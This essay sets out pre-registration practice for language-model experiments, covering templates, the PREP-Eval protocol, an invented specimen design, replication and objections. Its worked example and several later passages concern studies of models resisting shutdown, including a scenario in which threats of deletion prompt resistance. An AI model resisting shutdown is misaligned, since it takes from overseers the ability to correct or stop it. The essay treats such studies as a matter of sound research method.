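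Registration seems more clearly connected with planning. In the matched comparison, 55% of registered studies based their sample size on a power calculation, against 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 in registered studies and 116 in the others. Toth and colleagues found a stopping rule in 43% of registered studies and 2% of unregistered ones. For experiments on rare behaviours, where low power is often a bigger problem than false positives, better planning might be reason enough to register.

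Van den Akker and colleagues registered their own study and then departed from the plan. They had intended to count every registered hypothesis, but realised afterwards that including predictions of no effect would make the comparison unfair, so they excluded those predictions. They explained the change and reported both results, with p-values of 0.96 and 0.98, so readers can see that it made no difference.

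### What a registration for model experiments should contain

Vaccaro proposes a pre-registration template with entries for the temperature setting and the judge model, which psychologists' forms lack. Most of the template's entries cover choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing results.

The team gives the exact version of each model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", along with the date of access, the temperature and the limits on output length and retries. For a model whose weights are public, it gives a hash, a short code computed from the file that identifies it. It includes every prompt in full, because a paraphrase could hide an important change of wording. If a judge model will score the transcripts, the team registers the judge's version and instructions and says what it will do when judges disagree or refuse. It also names a primary outcome, a statistical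 test and a decision rule, and states how it will treat refusals and malformed responses.

A team running any robustness check, such as one across six models or ten paraphrases, must name every variant in advance and report them all afterwards.

The template allows changes to the design if the team writes the rules for them beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers add 500 tokens of context if a model gets fewer than 20% of pilot questions right, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it gets more than 90% right.

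The log of pilot runs is the entry with no close equivalent in most psychology studies. In it, the team reports how many prompts it tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped its hypotheses. Vaccaro says that trying fifteen prompts before registering one can be good practice but may raise the risk of a false positive. Collecting new transcripts removes that risk for the chosen prompt, but the prompt may still be unusual, and readers can see from the log that this is possible.

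*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations of all kinds, with six phases from setting goals to the final report. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before the main data collection. At the end of the sixth, they add a report that explains every departure from the plan. They can register privately, sharing the plan only with a regulator or review board. This suits dangerous material but prevents the public from checking the plan.

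PREP-Eval puts pilot tests after registration, whereas Vaccaro wants the registration to include the pilot history. Before the planned analysis, PREP-Eval also has evaluators explore the data for unexpected patterns and "adjust the analysis plan". This reintroduces the forking paths that registration is meant to prevent, unless readers treat every adjusted analysis as exploratory. Carro and colleagues consider the protocol a poor fit for urgent, purely exploratory or routine work. They illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what evaluators find.

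Neither proposal ensures that null results are published. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests a registry tied to a journal that would publish registered studies whatever their results, so that researchers could avoid repeating failed ideas. But a failed experiment is informative only if someone competent ran it, so experts would have to spend time reviewing submissions. Some research would stay private, and gaps in the registry might point novices towards dangerous topics. The post concludes that the registry is probably not worthwhile, and suggests small grants for writing up null results instead.

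### A specimen for the invented grid

The pre-registration for a study of 6 models, 4 system prompts and 5 scenarios could fit on about a page, with the prompts attached. All the details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Models A and B differ in how often they resist shutdown |
| Models | A to F, by exact version, at temperature 1, all run within one week |
| Prompts | Full text of the 4 system prompts and 5 scenarios attached |
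| Pilot log | 23 draft scenarios, 10 runs each on models C and D only; the team kept the five that the models understood best and will discard the pilot transcripts |
| Rule for changing the design | If C and D resist in fewer than 2 of 200 further pilot runs, use the five reserve scenarios attached |
| Primary outcome | Resistance by the strict rule; judge version and instructions attached; two people who don't know which model wrote a transcript read every one that the judge flags and make the final decision |
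| Refusals and errors | A refusal to take part counts as not resisting, with a separate count reported; the team repeats a run only if the model returns nothing |
| Primary comparison | A's total against B's over all 20 combinations of prompt and scenario, 1,000 runs each; two-sided test that shuffles the labels A and B within each combination |
| Family and correction | The primary comparison is a family of one, tested at 0.05 without correction; the other 14 pairs of models form a second family, tested in the same way with Holm's procedure at 0.05 |
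| Stopping rule | 50 runs per cell, analysed once when all 6,000 are complete; no extra runs |
| Reporting | Rates for all 120 cells under both scoring rules; every other analysis labelled exploratory |

Naming a single comparison in advance greatly increases power. With 1,000 runs per model, the test would detect a difference between resistance rates of 5% and 2% more than 90% of the time. If model A resisted in 50 runs and model B in 20, the p-value would be about 0.0004. That is well below the registered cut-off of 0.05, but above the cut-off of 0.00005 that applies if the paper's 960 comparisons form one family.

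This design has drawbacks. The two families together allow up to a 10% chance of at least one false positive, though a stricter team could divide 5% between them. Pooling can also hide a difference confined to one cell. If A resists 20% of the time in one cell and 2% everywhere else, its total would average about 29, compared with 20 for B, and the primary test would usually miss the difference. The table of all 120 cells would still show it, as an exploratory result to check on new runs. The findings also apply only to these prompts and scenarios. Testing whether A resists more than B in other situations would need many more scenarios, with the scenario as the unit of analysis.

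### Why not simply run it again?

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments that cost about $50 in total. Vaccaro quotes Horton and his co-authors as saying that it is hard to see the benefit of registration when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". A later version of Horton's paper accepts that researchers can try many prompts and report only favourable results. To counter this, it recommends publishing the code and repeating the experiment with many altered prompts, produced for example by translating the originals into another language and back.

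Vaccaro replies that cheap trials make registration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people no longer limits how many trials researchers can run in search of a result. She compares these trials with systematic reviews, which anyone can redo cheaply from published papers. Reviewers still register their plans, because they too can choose which studies and outcomes to include.

Both sides have a point, because fresh runs solve the main statistical problem without a formal registration. Suppose a team searches all 300 comparisons, picks the most striking, discards the original transcripts and tests the same two cells on new ones. If there is no real difference, the new test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, no matter how many comparisons the team searched. One well-powered comparison needs 160 runs per cell, so the check takes 320 transcripts, about a twentieth of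 the original grid.

The guarantee fails if the team can keep repeating the check in private. With a 5% chance of a false positive each time, 14 attempts have a 51% chance of producing at least one. The team therefore has to commit to a number of runs and to reporting the outcome. One dated sentence naming the two cells, the number of runs and the test is enough, and it is itself a registration. Replication by another team gives similar protection if failed replications also get published.

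Fresh runs of the same prompt can't show that a result holds for other prompts. The team can write ten paraphrases of the prompt, explore with five and keep the other five for confirmation. This is essential at temperature 0, where a second batch of runs on the same prompts would mostly repeat the first.

If a claim concerns one comparison, a confirmatory run that takes little compute is a good substitute for a full pre-registration. Pre-registration is more useful when the claim depends on a whole grid of comparisons, because rerunning the grid would repeat every choice about scenarios and scoring that went into it.

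### Objections to registration itself

A dishonest team could search privately, find a design that works and then register it as if it had run nothing. In Vaccaro's template, researchers declare that data collection has not begun and disclose their pilot runs. She concedes that people can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Carro and colleagues would have outsiders comment on the plan, because if they require even a small change, results already in hand no longer match it. With language models, a dishonest team could rerun the altered design in an hour, so outside review is a weak deterrent. It still helps, because the result then has to hold under a change that the team did not choose. A reviewer who adds one new scenario to every plan would make private searches much less useful.

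Some researchers object that registration favours significance tests over estimation or prediction. Vaccaro answers that a team can register any of these. In the specimen, the team could register an estimate of A's resistance rate instead of a test. If the true rate were 5%, 1,000 runs would give a 95% interval extending about 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. A team that plans to pull noisy cell estimates towards an average can register which cells it will pool and what prior it will use, since these choices could otherwise depend on the results.

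A more common fear is that pre-registration will make researchers lose unexpected discoveries. In an example that Discover published, a manipulation had no effect, but the researchers noticed a strong and unexpected pattern in the control trials. Registration supposedly makes their data worthless and forces them to run a new study predicting what they have already found. The data still have value, because the researchers can report the pattern as exploratory. They do need a new study to confirm it, which can be expensive in psychology. In language-model research, that study may take an afternoon, so there is much less reason to skip it.

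Critics also point out that any single registered design is arbitrary. A team that registers one prompt at one temperature has avoided choosing the best result, but another reasonable prompt might have given the opposite one. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. The specimen does this on a small scale by adding up 20 combinations. The team still has to justify the set it chooses, because a badly chosen set can dilute a real effect.

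The code that machine-learning researchers often publish leaves out the abandoned versions, so it isn't a sufficient check, though some consider it one. Vaccaro adds that reviewers seldom have time to try alternatives, and Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the published results. When the code does run, a sceptic can change the prompt and see what happens, as BlueDot's participant did with Palisade Research's shutdown environment. Such tests, which registration can't provide, help others discover that the original team's selection was too narrow. Registration limits what the team can select, so there is little reason to offer open code or registration without the other.

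The hardest objection to answer comes from Szollosi and others, who argue that registration can't repair a weak theory. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes a related complaint, that even a literature made up entirely of replicable findings might not add up to cumulative knowledge. Suppose a team registers the prediction that threatening a model with deletion will make it resist more, and it succeeds. Even a significant result wouldn't show whether the model has a drive for self-preservation, wants to finish its task, or is acting out a familiar story, because it fits all three explanations.

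Registration can help a little if the team must also write down which result would count against its theory. Google DeepMind's version, in which the shutdown came after the task, was a good test because a survival drive and a wish to finish the task would have produced different results. A team that can't name such a result before running the experiment should probably call it exploratory.

### Subjects that change or disappear

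A company can withdraw a language model at any time, whereas psychologists can recruit new participants years after a study. The GPT-3 models used in the first version of Horton's paper are already deprecated. A provider may also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. Other researchers can rescore stored transcripts after a model is withdrawn, but they can't test new prompts on it. Models with public weights avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

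A team that wants to confirm a result should do so soon, because the models named in its plan may become obsolete or unavailable. Waiting for a journal adds to this risk, since a registered report needs its plan approved before the first run. The registered psychology papers in van den Akker and colleagues' comparison took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance. Instead of listing versions, the team can register a rule, such as testing the newest general-purpose model that each of six named developers offers on the day the runs begin. This leaves the team as little choice as a list would, as long as the registration defines "general-purpose" and the paper reports the exact versions used.

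Prompts published in advance may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then recognise the test. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration hidden until they choose to release it, and its date still proves when they wrote it. A team can also publish only a hash of the prompts and release the text after the runs, so that readers can check that the prompts didn't change.
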